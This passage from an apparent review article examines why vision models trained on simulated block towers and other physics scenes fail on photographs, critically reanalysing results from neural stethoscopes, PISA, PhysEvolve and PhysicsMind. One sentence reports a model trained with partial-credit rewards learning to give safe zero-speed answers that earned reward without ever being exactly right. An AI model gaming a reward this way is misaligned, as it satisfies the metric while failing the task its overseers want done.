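The network trained on hard towers averaged 51%. It predicted a fall about equally often whether or not the towers stood, for 65% and 66% of the two kinds that stand and for 66% and 67% of the two kinds that fall. Predicting a fall is always wrong for a tower that stands, so the network scored only 35% and 34% on those two kinds.

The network predicted a fall about two-thirds of the time, whatever the kind of tower, which is a bias toward one answer. If it had learned the reversed cue ("if every block would balance alone, the tower falls"), it would have been right on hard towers and wrong on easy ones. But it did no better on hard towers, the kind it had trained on, than on easy ones.

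This is surprising, because the reversed cue would have given the right answer for every training picture. Fuchs and colleagues attribute the 51% to misleading visual cues, but the scores look more like a failure to learn anything useful from hard towers. A shortage of pictures can't be the whole reason, since the version trained on easy towers had just as many. Perhaps the easy towers in the full set help a network find useful features, which it can then refine on the hard ones.

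### How a neural stethoscope works

To measure and change what the networks were using, Fuchs and colleagues attached a neural stethoscope, a small second network that takes the main network's internal numbers as input and learns to predict something else from them, such as local stability. Each network has a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are, and training adjusts the network to make this number smaller. The stethoscope always tries to reduce its own loss. The main network reduces a combined loss:

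L = L(main task) + λ · L(stethoscope task)

If λ is zero, the stethoscope does not affect what the main network learns. If λ is positive, the main network also learns features that help the stethoscope, which makes the second task an auxiliary task. If λ is negative, the main network learns to make the information harder for the stethoscope to find. This is called adversarial training because the two networks have opposing objectives.

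Suppose one version of the main network has a loss of 0.10 on its own task and leaves the stethoscope with a loss of 0.20, while another version has losses of 0.12 and 0.60. With λ = 1, the combined losses are 0.30 and 0.72, so training favours the first version. With λ = −1, they are −0.10 and −0.48, so training favours the second, which is slightly worse at judging towers but makes local stability much harder for the stethoscope to predict.

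Fuchs and colleagues set λ to zero and attached stethoscopes to several layers of a trained network. The stethoscopes' accuracy on local stability peaked at a late layer and then declined, while their accuracy on global stability kept improving. The network seems to have computed a good deal about individual blocks before reaching its answer, even though the answer depends on the whole tower.

### Suppressing the cue

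Fuchs and colleagues then used adversarial training to suppress information about local stability in the network trained on easy towers. They gave the main network the correct answers only for easy towers, but trained the stethoscope on local stability for all four kinds. Accuracy on hard towers rose from 66% to 88%, and accuracy on easy towers stayed high. When λ was about −10 or lower, training put so much weight on making the stethoscope fail that the main network's own predictions got worse.

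The extra pictures of hard towers might have helped by themselves. To check this, Fuchs and colleagues kept the same pictures and local labels but made λ positive, so that the network learned to detect local stability better. Its accuracy on hard towers fell, so the extra pictures alone were not enough, and emphasising the local cue did harm.

But the improvement may have another cause. On every hard tower, the right global answer is the opposite of the local label. The tower at 0, 0.6 and 0.2, for instance, is locally unstable but stands. Adversarial training pushes the network's features towards the opposite of the local label, so on hard towers it may also push them directly towards the right answer. A positive λ would push them away from it, so the comparison can't rule this out. One could check by keeping one kind of hard tower out of the stethoscope's training and testing the main network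 on that kind.

Adversarial training also didn't erase the information about local stability. In *Neural Stethoscopes*, an earlier version of the study, Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018) froze the main network after adversarial training and let the stethoscope keep learning. It soon predicted local stability as well as a stethoscope on an ordinary network did. The main network had apparently kept changing how it stored the information, which made it harder to use.

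### Adding a better question

For the network trained on hard towers, Fuchs and colleagues used a positive λ and gave the stethoscope a different second task, predicting the contact at which the tower would fail. This raised the main network's accuracy from 51% to 90%. The improvement appeared when λ was between 0.5 and 16. With smaller values the second task had too little influence, and with much larger ones it outweighed the main task.

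A label that marks where a tower failed gives a network more information than one that records only whether it fell. With only the second kind of label, the network has to infer which of several contacts was responsible. The result shows that hard towers contain enough information to learn from, and that the original labels made it difficult to find. The network may not have learned the centre-of-mass rule itself, but if it had learned only the reversed cue, it would have failed on easy towers.

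### From this cue to photographs

The stethoscope study uses only simulated scenes. Easy and hard towers have the same kinds of textures, lights and camera angles, so the drop in accuracy from 98% to 66% can't come from a change in appearance. The study shows that a shortcut alone can cause a large loss of accuracy, but it can't show that the same shortcut causes the failure on photographs.

Mistaking local stability for global stability can't explain failures on two-block towers, because they have only one contact and the two are always the same. Yet GoogLeNet lost the most accuracy between simulation and photographs on two-block towers, and the 2025 vision language model also did badly on the shorter real towers. Any shortcut behind those failures must involve something else, probably in how the simulator renders its images.

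Local stability may matter more for the models in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*. In their training towers only the top block is displaced, so every tower is easy in Fuchs and colleagues' sense. Training therefore didn't require the models to learn how a displaced lower block affects the balance, which they would need for some of the photographs. But checking neighbouring blocks was enough for 84% of Uddenberg and colleagues' four-block towers, so this shortcut alone probably wouldn't reduce accuracy to 60%.

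The same pictures contain an even simpler shortcut, since a few pixels along the centre line may be enough to tell whether the tower stands. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest that their models also relied on "non-robust" features, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training pictures but stop working when the pictures change. The models did well on new Cubeworld towers, so this was not ordinary overfitting. A shortcut that works throughout Cubeworld but not outside it would produce both that success and the failure on photographs.

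A network can also learn an accurate method that works only for one kind of tower. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 200,000 pictures of simulated four-block towers and tested them on stable towers that looked about to fall. In the most deceptive group, at one contact between blocks, the centre of mass of the blocks above was 0.4 block widths off centre, close to the edge at 0.5. People consistently predicted that these towers would fall, but even LeNet, a small network designed to recognise handwritten digits, correctly predicted that 93% of them would stand. The networks were clearly not relying on the precarious look that misleads people.

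Yet the same networks performed at chance on three-block towers, even though the pictures were rendered the same way. AlexNet with ImageNet pre-training judged 95% of four-block towers correctly, but only 51% of three-block towers and 78.5% of five-block towers. People judged 76.5% of the three-block towers correctly.

A network may have learned how four-block towers look at particular places in the image. It may also have predicted a fall for nearly every three-block tower, because Zhang and colleagues gave these towers larger displacements to keep half of them unstable, and displacements that large would usually topple a four-block tower. For this test, they don't report wrong predictions of a fall separately from wrong predictions of stability.

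Training on more than one height seems to prevent such a collapse. Lerer and colleagues trained GoogLeNet on two- and four-block towers, and it was right on 82% of simulated three-block towers, compared with 87% when its training included them. Li and colleagues' network scored 87% on towers of 4 and 6 blocks after training only on towers of 10 and 14. Single-height training is therefore a more likely cause of the collapse than the smaller number of blocks.

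### Can the models see the blocks?

A model could have learned exactly when towers fall and still fail on photographs because it locates the blocks incorrectly. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving models some of the information in symbolic or schematic form. If a model predicted falls well from a list of block positions but badly from photographs, its errors would come from visual perception.

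Li and colleagues' robot experiment gives some support to this explanation. Their network did no better than chance on pictures of real blocks, but it did much better after they reduced every picture to an outline. The real blocks' physics was the same in both cases, so the pictures' appearance must have caused much of the failure. However, an outline makes the blocks easier to find and also removes any shortcut based on colour or shading, and the experiment doesn't show which of these effects mattered.

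PhysNet could have provided a more direct test, because it predicted each block's outline at several times, including zero seconds, before anything had moved. That first prediction requires locating the blocks but no physics. If it was accurate on photographs where the stability judgment was wrong, the network must have found the blocks and then misjudged their stability. But Lerer and colleagues report accuracy only for the final outlines, and only on simulated towers.

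Researchers tested which parts of a picture influenced PhysNet by covering one area at a time with a grey patch. In one example, the prediction changed only when the patch covered the unstable contact between the middle and top blocks. This suggests that the network relied on the relevant area, but not that it applied the right rule there. In an easy tower that falls, the local and global failures are at the same contact, so networks using either rule would depend on the same part of the picture. Fuchs and colleagues note that maps of which areas influence a prediction can be misleading, because in earlier work one kind of map stayed the same even for pictures altered to confuse the network as much as possible.

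### Do real blocks behave differently?

Even the correct stability rule may give the wrong answer for some of the photographs. PhysNet overestimated the stability of real towers, and Lerer and colleagues thought physical differences were the likely reason. If the imperfect wooden cubes or the lifting of the pole made some balanced towers fall, a network that had learned the correct rule would wrongly predict that those towers would stand. But a network that underestimated how far blocks overhang in photographs would also overestimate stability.

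We can estimate how large the physical differences would have to be. Suppose a network has accuracy a in simulation, and a share f of real towers do the opposite of what they would do in the simulator. If the network sees photographs perfectly and its mistakes are unrelated to these reversals, its accuracy on photographs is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

For GoogLeNet, the required values of f are:

| Height | Accuracy in simulation | Accuracy on photographs | Real towers that would have to behave differently |
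|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks | 92.6% | 69.6% | 27% |
| Three blocks | 86.7% | 69.8% | 23% |
| Four blocks | 82.3% | 69.9% | 19% |

These shares are implausibly large. If a two-block tower's offset is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 block width, moving the tipping point from 0.5 to 0.45 changes the outcome for only 5% of towers. Changing it for 27% would require moving the tipping point to 0.23 or 0.77. Real imperfections would matter more if the researchers stacked most towers near the tipping point, but they don't report the offsets.

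The shares also don't rise with height, as one would expect if physical differences were the cause. Taller towers have more contacts where something can go wrong, and differences in weight between the cubes can affect them. In a two-block tower the weights don't matter, because only the top cube's own centre counts. Friction hardly matters either while a tower is at rest on level surfaces, since nothing pushes the blocks sideways. (There are too few photographs to show that the shares really fall with height, but they give no sign of the expected rise.)

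The strongest evidence against this explanation is that different networks get very different scores on the same photographs. Lerer and colleagues' GoogLeNet scored ten points higher with pre-training than without it, and the networks of Groth and colleagues ranged from 52.5% to 74.7%. Physical differences between real and simulated blocks may help explain why even the best systems stop at about 75%, but not why other models do so much worse.

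### Did narrow training overwrite something useful?

A model trained on many photographs has visual features that work on them. Training it further on thousands of pictures of a simulated grey room could replace these features with ones that work only on those pictures. Researchers call this loss of earlier knowledge during later training catastrophic forgetting.

GoogLeNet's results are evidence against the idea that models generally fail on photographs because training on simulated images damages their pre-trained features. Training all its parameters on simulated towers gave a score of 69.0% on photographs, compared with 62.5% from leaving those features unchanged and fitting a simple formula to them. However, Lerer and colleagues varied the backgrounds and lighting in the simulations, which may have protected the features that photographs need.

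Cubeworld lacks that variety, so forgetting remains more plausible for the 2025 models. Small adapters reduce the risk of forgetting, but those in the visual encoder still change how the model processes every picture.

Before fine-tuning, the models judged the stability of simulated towers at around chance, so they probably had little of that skill to lose. But fine-tuning may have made them worse at seeing real blocks. Asking them before and after training on towers to count the blocks in a photograph, or name the colour of the top one, could test this.

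Narrow training can also leave a model's earlier abilities intact but teach it a skill that doesn't work in other settings. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* trained Qwen3-VL-8B on a three-picture version of its block-lifting task. The model received a picture of a block beside a tower, then a picture after each of two moves, and had to give the final move. It learned this well but couldn't do the original one-picture task, and a model trained on the one-picture task couldn't do the three-picture version, even though the blocks looked the same and the reward hadn't changed. The paper concludes that its models learn task-specific shortcuts, although in this case the model may just have overfitted to one format.

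### An experiment that would separate the causes

The blocks in the real-tower photographs differ from the simulated blocks in both appearance and physics. The set of towers also differs, because people stacked the real ones and a program generated the simulated ones. We therefore can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone which difference caused it. Based on the comparisons above, appearance is the more likely main cause, but those comparisons combine results from different networks and training sets.

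A better experiment would use the same towers throughout. Researchers could build several hundred real towers, measure the position of every block, photograph each tower and record whether it stands. They could then enter the measurements into the simulator, render a matching picture and compute what the simulated tower does. Each tower would have two pictures and two outcomes, so they could score a model trained on ordinary simulated towers in four ways. The numbers below are invented to show how the results would differ:

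| If the problem is | Rendered picture, simulated outcome | Rendered picture, real outcome | Photograph, simulated outcome | Photograph, real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Physics only | 80% | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Both | 80% | 65% | 60% | 55% |

Testing the model on a photograph and a rendering of the same tower, and scoring both predictions against the same outcome, measures the effect of appearance. To measure the effect of physics, one can score its prediction for a single picture against both the real and the simulated outcome. Counting how often those outcomes differ requires no model, and would also show how high a model that followed the simulator's rules perfectly could score on real towers.

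If appearance matters, the researchers could ask the model how far each block overhangs in the photographs. Poor answers would suggest that it can't perceive the blocks accurately, and repeating the question at intervals during training would show whether it had lost that ability. If the answers were good but the stability judgments were still wrong, the model would more likely be relying on a shortcut. The researchers could look for the shortcut by changing one feature of the rendered pictures at a time, starting with the shadows or the background, until the model's accuracy fell.

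## What makes simulated training carry over to real scenes?

Simulated training carries over best when the simulated scenes vary in the same ways as real ones, such as in camera position. It helps more reliably with questions about what is already visible, such as where an object is, than with predictions of what will happen next. Several reported successes at prediction look much weaker when compared with a simple baseline.

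### Finding objects in photographs

In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains* (2025), Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues trained vision language models to locate an object in an image. They divided each image into nine equal regions and asked questions such as "Where is the red square?", with the nine regions as the possible answers. Each of the 1,296 training images showed a single coloured shape on a black background. Every position was equally common, so a model could not do well by favouring one answer.

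The researchers then asked 8,548 questions about photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. For comparison, they also trained each model on 1,296 COCO photographs, balanced in the same way:

| Model | Accuracy on photographs before training | After synthetic pictures | After COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30% | 43% | 67% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45% | 65% | 64% |
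| Molmo | 37% | 58% | 45% |
| Qwen2-VL | 39% | 60% | 61% |
| CLIP | 22% | 22% | 36% |

The scores after training are averages over five runs on a large test set, so the gains are not noise. Training LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL on synthetic pictures helped about as much as training them on the same number of photographs.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that synthetic training beats training on the whole COCO set of about 161,000 examples. This is true of every model except CLIP, but some of the models stopped giving valid answers after training on the full COCO set. LLaVA-NeXT produced empty answers, and Molmo repeated words such as "left" and "center". The researchers used the same training settings for both sets, and these may not suit a set more than 100 times as large.

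Training on shapes against a black background helped with photographs, but training on towers in a grey room did not. The shapes probably helped because the models could already find objects but were bad at naming the region. Qwen2-VL, for example, tended to label objects in the middle of the left side as being at the top or bottom. Just 130 synthetic pictures gave most of the improvement, which also suggests that training mainly corrected the models' answers rather than teaching them to find objects.

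Qwen2-VL scored 99% on synthetic pictures but only 60% on photographs. Clutter may explain part of the difference, since the photographs contain seven objects on average. Adding three irrelevant objects to each training picture raised LLaVA-NeXT's score on photographs from 42% to 54%, but it did not change Qwen2-VL's score and lowered LLaVA-OneVision's from 65% to 60%.

Naming the region an object occupies is a perceptual task, because the answer depends only on where the object is in the image. Judging stability requires much more precise positions, and the model then has to work out what gravity will do. A model could therefore name the right region every time without being able to predict whether a tower will fall. Rizzoli and colleagues leave causal and temporal reasoning to future work.

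In *SIMS-V*, Brown, Ray and colleagues (2025) found similar gains with video. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, LLaVA-Video, on 25,000 questions about simulated tours of furnished rooms. Its score on spatial questions about real videos rose from 36.0% to 44.4%. It rose nearly as much, from 30.7% to 38.4%, on a version of the test with fewer questions that a model can answer without watching the videos.

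The model improved from 15% to 35% at estimating distances and from 32% to 58% at recalling the order in which objects appeared, but it became slightly worse at counting objects and judging their size. Estimating distances should help with judging towers, though the test includes no physical predictions.

### Describing a tower to a larger model

Balazadeh and colleagues did test predictions. Their Falling Tower dataset contains 4,864 simulated stacks, with questions about which objects are present and whether they will stay still, as well as the 20 photographs of 3D-printed stacks. They fine-tuned PaliGemma on the simulations to answer the questions directly. Separately, they used the simulations to train it as a Physics Context Builder, a small model that describes a scene for a larger one.

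The simulator stores the shape, colour and position of every object. A program turns this record into text, and a small model learns to produce that text from the picture alone. When someone asks a question, a larger model receives the picture and the small model's description. The larger model needs no further training, which is useful because outsiders often can't retrain commercial models.

The directly fine-tuned model judged 87.6% of simulated stacks correctly, but only 65.0% of real ones (13 of 20 photographs, with a 95% interval of 43% to 82%). Balazadeh and colleagues call this transfer successful, but PaliGemma scored the same without this training, apparently by answering "stable" every time, which is right for 13 of the 20 stacks.

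The training probably carried over to some extent, since the fine-tuned model seems to have recognised all seven unstable stacks. But the model clearly lost accuracy on real stacks. If it were still right 87.6% of the time, the chance of it getting 13 or fewer of 20 right would be less than 1%.

The errors are also hard to interpret because every photograph with a varied background shows a stable stack. Six photographs are of this kind, and the other 14 show seven stable and seven unstable stacks against a clean background. The fine-tuned model seems to have misclassified seven stable stacks as unstable. Its score on the clean photographs could therefore be as low as seven of 14, if all seven errors were there, or as high as 13 of 14, if six of the errors were on varied backgrounds. In the second case, the background was the main obstacle. Balazadeh and colleagues could settle this by reporting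 results for the two groups separately.

The model had no trouble recognising the real objects:

| Question about the photographs | PaliGemma without this training | Fine-tuned on simulated stacks |
|---|---|---|
| How many objects are there? | 90% | 100% |
| How many are above or below a given object? | 70% | 100% |
| Which object is above or below a given object? | 65% | 95% |
| Will a given object stay still? | 75% | 70% |
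| Will the whole stack stay still? | 65% | 65% |

Simulated training therefore improved perception of real stacks, which is evidence that such training doesn't generally damage a model's perception of photographs. But the model could name the objects in order without measuring how far each one overhangs, so it could still have misjudged the distances that matter for stability.

The context builder helped every larger model in simulation, but its effect on photographs was small and uneven:

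| Larger model | Simulated stacks, alone | Simulated stacks, with descriptions | Real stacks, alone | Real stacks, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 85.1% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.1% | 84.7% | 36.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 84.9% | 60.0% | 57.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 46.4% | 83.1% | 73.7% | 76.5% |

GPT-4o improved most. It judged three more photographs correctly with descriptions than without, which brought its total to one more than it would have got by always answering "stable". The percentages imply that the four models together gave 44 correct answers out of 78 without descriptions and 46 out of 76 with them (some answers are missing). There are too few answers to show whether the method works on real stacks.

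In simulation, the four models started up to 14 points apart but ended within about two points of each other. If the larger models were using their own knowledge of physics to interpret the descriptions, the better ones would probably have stayed ahead. The small model's descriptions may instead have largely given away the answer, which would mean that it was doing much of the physics as well as the perception. Giving the larger models only the exact positions of the objects would test this.

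### Learning how things fall

The best evidence that simulation can teach physical prediction comes from Open-Sora, an openly available video generator. In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) gave it a picture of an object in mid-air and had it generate a video of what happens next. They compared the results with videos they had filmed of 361 real objects falling in kitchens, offices, parks and other places, each released from a wire too thin to see.

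After its initial training on a large collection of videos, the model went through further training, called post-training, on 5,000 simulated videos of objects dropping, often onto a small pile of other objects. The objects were 3D scans of real household items.

The researchers measured error as the average distance, across frames, between the centre of the falling object in the model's video and its centre in the true video. On real videos, post-training reduced this error by 57%, from 0.175 to 0.076. On simulated videos with new objects and backgrounds, the error fell by 78%, from 0.130 to 0.028. A second stage of training, which rewarded the model when the motion in its videos matched the simulated motion, reduced the error further, to 0.067 on real videos and 0.022 on simulated ones.

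The model improved on both simulated and real videos, but it remained about three times less accurate on the real ones. It also did better on real videos than every other generator tested, including OpenAI's Sora (0.174) and CogVideoX (0.138), the best of the others.

Part of this improvement may come from learning simply that unsupported objects fall. Before post-training, the generators often left the object hanging in the air and sometimes moved it upwards, so learning this alone would reduce their error a lot. Comparing the trained model with a program that drops every object at the same rate, as if all of them were at an average distance from the camera, would help test this.

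The distance matters because of perspective. If an object starts at height Y₀ and distance Z from the camera, its vertical position in the image after t seconds is

y(t) = (f / Z) · (Y₀ − ½gt²)

where f is the camera's focal length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. After 0.2 seconds, any dropped object has fallen about 20 centimetres, but this looks twice as far in the picture if the object is 2 metres away as it does at 4 metres.

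The researchers had matched the camera heights and distances in the simulations to those in the real videos. When they tested the model on simulated drops from greater heights or distances than in its training, its average error in predicting the landing time rose from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds. A fall of 1.5 metres takes about 0.55 seconds. They conclude that the model may struggle to learn a general law that combines gravity and perspective.

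A single picture also leaves the landing time uncertain, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one that is further away and higher up. The researchers trained a model on a dataset designed to have this ambiguity, then generated 128 videos from each of 50 pictures. The individual falls were physically plausible, but for all 50 pictures the distribution of landing times differed significantly from the correct one.

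Initial training on ordinary video helped. The generator did worse when the researchers reset most of it to random values and trained it only on the simulated drops. GoogLeNet also did worse on photographs of towers without its earlier training on real images.

*What about gravity in video generation?* (2025), by other researchers, builds on this result with a different way of rewarding a model for realistic motion, again using only synthetic training videos. On the same 361 real videos, it reports larger gains than any of the three reward methods in the PISA study.

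### Practising in worlds that a simulator checks

In *PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B creates its own simulated training scenes by writing short programs that build them, for example with balls, walls and platforms separated by pits. A physics engine runs each program and discards scenes that break the rules or in which nothing happens. For some questions, it reruns the scene with a wall and all but one ball removed to determine where that ball would land.

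The engine then produces a multiple-choice question, such as which pit the ball would fall into without the wall. The model is given a video of the original scene and chooses an answer. It receives a reward only if its choice exactly matches the answer the engine calculated, so it can't be rewarded for its own mistakes. Training with GRPO improves both the model's scenes and its answers.

The researchers compared this method with a simpler one, in which the engine runs each scene only once and the model earns partial credit for nearly right answers. This encouraged the model to give safe answers, such as a speed of zero. When predicting what would happen next, it earned an average reward of 0.37 without any exactly correct answers in 100 rounds.

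Yet the simpler method did better overall on CausalPhys, a test with questions about real videos:

| Questions about real videos | Number | Original model | Simpler method | PhysEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,057 | 53.9% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| Anticipating what will happen | 896 | 55.9% | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Collisions only (part of anticipation) | 300 | 53.7% | 50.7% | 51.7% |
| Effects of a change to the scene | 573 | 42.8% | 45.9% | 45.0% |

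PhysEvolve's overall gain of 0.56 points is 17 questions. About 66 of its replies were unreadable and counted as wrong, so a small difference in that number could account for the whole gain. The researchers also trained each version only once. A version that never ran scenes a second time scored 51.4%, so the three trained versions differ from one another by much more than PhysEvolve differs from the original model.

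The researchers emphasise PhysEvolve's gains in anticipation and in judging the effects of changes. The simpler method also improved on both, even though it produced no training questions about changes to a scene. PhysEvolve's score for collisions in real videos fell slightly, although it had simulated collisions directly.

Other tests provide better evidence of learning. On 410 questions about thrown objects in PhysBench, a broad test of physical reasoning, PhysEvolve correctly answered 69 that the original model got wrong and missed only 33 that the original got right, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

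The largest gain was on ContPhy, a set of simulated scenes with materials such as cloth and soft bodies. Accuracy on questions about how to get a ball into a chosen pit rose from 20% to 44% (18 to 40 of 90 questions). Hu and colleagues attribute this to a general understanding of interventions, because the training scenes contained only rigid objects. However, the training and test questions have almost the same wording, and both concern balls, pits and removable walls. The model may have learned how to answer this type of question. In one example, the original model chose two of the three options, while the trained model chose only the correct one.

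### What the more successful methods share

To compare these results, one can calculate how much of the original error each kind of training removed. The studies measure very different things, so the comparison is only rough:

| Study | Task | Error removed in simulation | Error removed in real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Michel and colleagues | generating a fall | 78% | 57% |
| Jin and colleagues | handling objects with a robot | 41% | 33% |
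| Rizzoli and colleagues, Qwen2-VL | locating an object | 97% | 34% |
| Balazadeh and colleagues, direct fine-tuning | judging a stack | 80% | 0% |

The robot study in the table is *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In both this study and the PISA study, most of the gains in simulation carried over to the real world, and both teams had prepared their simulations for the conditions of the real test. The PISA team matched the camera and distances to their real videos, while Jin and colleagues varied the simulated scenes widely.

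The robot study is especially useful because it changed one feature of the training scenes at a time. The researchers trained a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, and carried out more than 10,000 trials on real robots. The five tasks included stacking bowls and picking up a hammer to hit a block. Averaged across these tasks, the success rates were:

| What varied between training scenes | Success with real robots |
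|---|---|
| None of the five features | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

Varying the camera position or table height helped more than varying the colours and lights. This may be because the robot has to locate objects, and a fixed view lets it learn movements that work only for that view. A similar problem could affect stability judgments. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, the camera angle and block size never changed, so a model could learn which pixels to check without learning to measure an overhang. Lerer and colleagues varied the camera position, and their networks did better on photographs.

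Jin and colleagues also compared the effects of realistic images and realistic physics. More realistic lighting and shadows improved performance on real robots, up to a point. Giving the simulator unrealistic gravity, friction and bounciness did less harm than crude rendering. This agrees with the evidence from block towers that differences in appearance matter more than differences in physics. However, a robot can correct a small error as it moves, unlike a model judging a photograph.

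Reinforcement learning helped the robots much more than it helped the models that moved blocks. The real robots' average success rate was 5.6% after they learned to imitate demonstrations, 33.4% after reinforcement learning in simulation, and 42.8% when the simulated scenes also varied. But their success rate in simulation rose too, from 18% to 53%, so reinforcement learning mostly taught them the tasks. The robots also received new images as they moved, whereas the block-moving models gave one answer per picture and received no image of the result.

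Balanced data helps in a different way, by removing shortcuts. Rizzoli and colleagues' models couldn't succeed by always naming the centre, and the network in Fuchs and colleagues' neural stethoscope study did best when trained on data where checking neighbouring blocks gave the right answer only half the time. But researchers can balance only the cues they think of, so a dataset with equal numbers of every shape, colour and outcome could still contain a pattern in how the simulator draws shadows.

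Another option is to separate perception from physics completely, as visual de-animation did in 2017. *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a modern version that requires no training on physics questions. It reconstructs the objects in a video in three dimensions, tracks them, and fits equations to their motion. To answer what would happen without a certain object, it removes that object from the reconstruction and calculates the new motion.

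Reconstructing a scene and applying physical equations to it raised accuracy by 38 points on CLEVRER, a set of simulated collisions, and by 8 points on Physion++, another simulated test, compared with asking the same vision language model to reason step by step. The equations work the same way for real and simulated objects, so success in real scenes depends mainly on how accurately the system reconstructs them. Accurate reconstruction was probably already the main difficulty for visual de-animation.

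## Do general-purpose models show the same gap?

General-purpose models here are those trained mostly on ordinary images and video, with no extra training on simulated physics. Some of them show the opposite gap. GPT-5, for example, answers questions about filmed scenes better than questions about simulated versions of them. Others do about equally well on both, and most video generators do slightly better on simulated scenes.

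Much of this evidence comes from a few dozen questions. Many of the models also score close to chance on every kind of picture, as the untuned models did on Cubeworld, so their scores can't drop much on photographs.

### The same scene, filmed and simulated

*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on filmed and simulated scenes of an irregular object hanging from a string. A hand holds the object off balance, and the model answers two multiple-choice questions about the picture: where the suspension point is relative to the object's centre, and which way the object will turn when released.

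Like the tower task, this one depends on the centre of mass. A hanging object comes to rest with its centre of mass directly below the point it hangs from. If that point is to the right of the centre of mass, the left side drops and the object turns anticlockwise. Anyone who knows this can work out the second answer from the first.

The researchers planned the filmed set-ups in a two-dimensional physics simulator so the dimensions would match. The simulated pictures have cleaner edges and plainer backgrounds than the filmed ones.

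| Model | Filmed scenes | Simulated scenes | Change in correct answers, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70% | 35% | −14 |
| o4-mini | 52.5% | 27.5% | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 32.5% | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.5% | 17.5% | −6 |
| Grok-4 | 42.5% | 27.5% | −6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 55% | 57.5% | +1 |
| GLM-4.5V | 35% | 37.5% | +1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.5% | 40% | +3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 37.5% | +5 |

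There are only 20 filmed and 20 simulated scenes. Scores for each type of question move in steps of five points, which implies 20 questions of each type, or 40 in total, for each kind of scene. (The paper lists only 40 centre-of-mass questions altogether, perhaps because it counts each one once for both versions.)

If GPT-5 were equally good at both kinds of scene, a difference as large as its 14-answer drop would occur less than 1% of the time. For o4-mini the figure is about 4%, which is weak evidence when nine models are compared. The other seven differences could easily be noise. These estimates slightly overstate the evidence for a gap, because the two questions about a scene depend on the same offset and so aren't fully independent.

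Still, all five models in the table that are available only through their makers did worse on simulated scenes, by an average of 21.5 points. All four that Mak and colleagues class as open did at least slightly better, with an average gain of 6.25 points.

Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. But a model that knows only that the object will turn one way or the other can score about 50% on the second question. Several of the scores near 50% may therefore reflect very little physical reasoning. GPT-5's 35% on simulated scenes is also compatible with guessing.

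The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the kind of picture. GPT-5 scored 70% when asked for an answer directly, but 50% when the prompt also named the relevant physical law. GPT-4o scored 37.5% in one of the paper's tables and 60% in another, apparently on the same questions with the same kind of prompt. A 15-point gap between filmed and simulated scenes is hard to interpret when scores vary this much for other reasons.

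The labels of the two question types also seem to be swapped in one of the paper's tables. GPT-5 scores 60% on position and 80% on rotation in the main results, but 80% on position and 60% on rotation in the comparison with simulation, and the same reversal appears for other models. This doesn't affect the overall scores, but it makes it unclear which question type caused more of the drop.

### What a reversed gap means

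Mak and colleagues suggest that the closed models do better on filmed scenes because they trained on web images, which look more like a real tabletop than like a simplified rendering. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that varies the training data to test it.

If that is right, GPT-5 and the models trained on Cubeworld both depend on the look of their training data. The Cubeworld models lost accuracy on photographs, while GPT-5, which presumably learned mostly from photographs, lost accuracy on simulated scenes.

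GPT-5 did better on the photographs than on the plainer pictures, which also suggests that shadows, textures and uneven lighting are not the whole reason models struggle with photographs.

A good score on photographs doesn't prove that a model has learned physics that it can apply elsewhere. An object's outline should be at least as easy to find in a plain rendering as in a photograph, and the same rule determines which way the object turns. People judged simulated and real towers about equally well. Testing people on both the photographs and the simulated pictures of hanging objects would show whether the simulated ones leave out something that viewers need.

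Not every comparison shows a reversal. In the small Falling Tower test, untuned models had no consistent advantage on either kind of picture.

### Generating the motion

Mak and colleagues also gave seven video generators the first frame of each scene and a description of the set-up, and had them generate what happens next. They then compared the object's outline in the generated video with its outline in the true one, using intersection over union (IoU):

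IoU = area covered by both outlines / area covered by at least one

An IoU of 1 means the outlines match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap. Six of the seven generators scored higher on simulated scenes. Google's Veo 3.1, for instance, scored 0.02 on filmed scenes and 0.15 on simulated ones. The exception was OpenAI's Sora 2, which scored 0.16 on filmed scenes and 0.08 on simulated ones.

All of these scores are low. The best is 0.18, on simulated scenes. Two identical squares would get the same score if one were shifted sideways by about 70% of its width.

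The researchers conclude that the generators overfit to simple synthetic shapes. But a plain shape on a plain background is easier to redraw, and easier for the scoring software to outline, whatever a generator was trained on. The result may therefore reflect how well the generators draw more than how well they understand physics. It doesn't contradict GPT-5's reversed gap, because choosing an answer doesn't require drawing.

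### Possible and impossible events

Another kind of test measures whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones. It comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind, with 1,416 videos rendered in Unreal Engine, a program for making video games.

The videos cover four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths, and can't pass through one another. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick in it:

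| | Ball keeps rolling straight | Ball changes direction |
|---|---|---|
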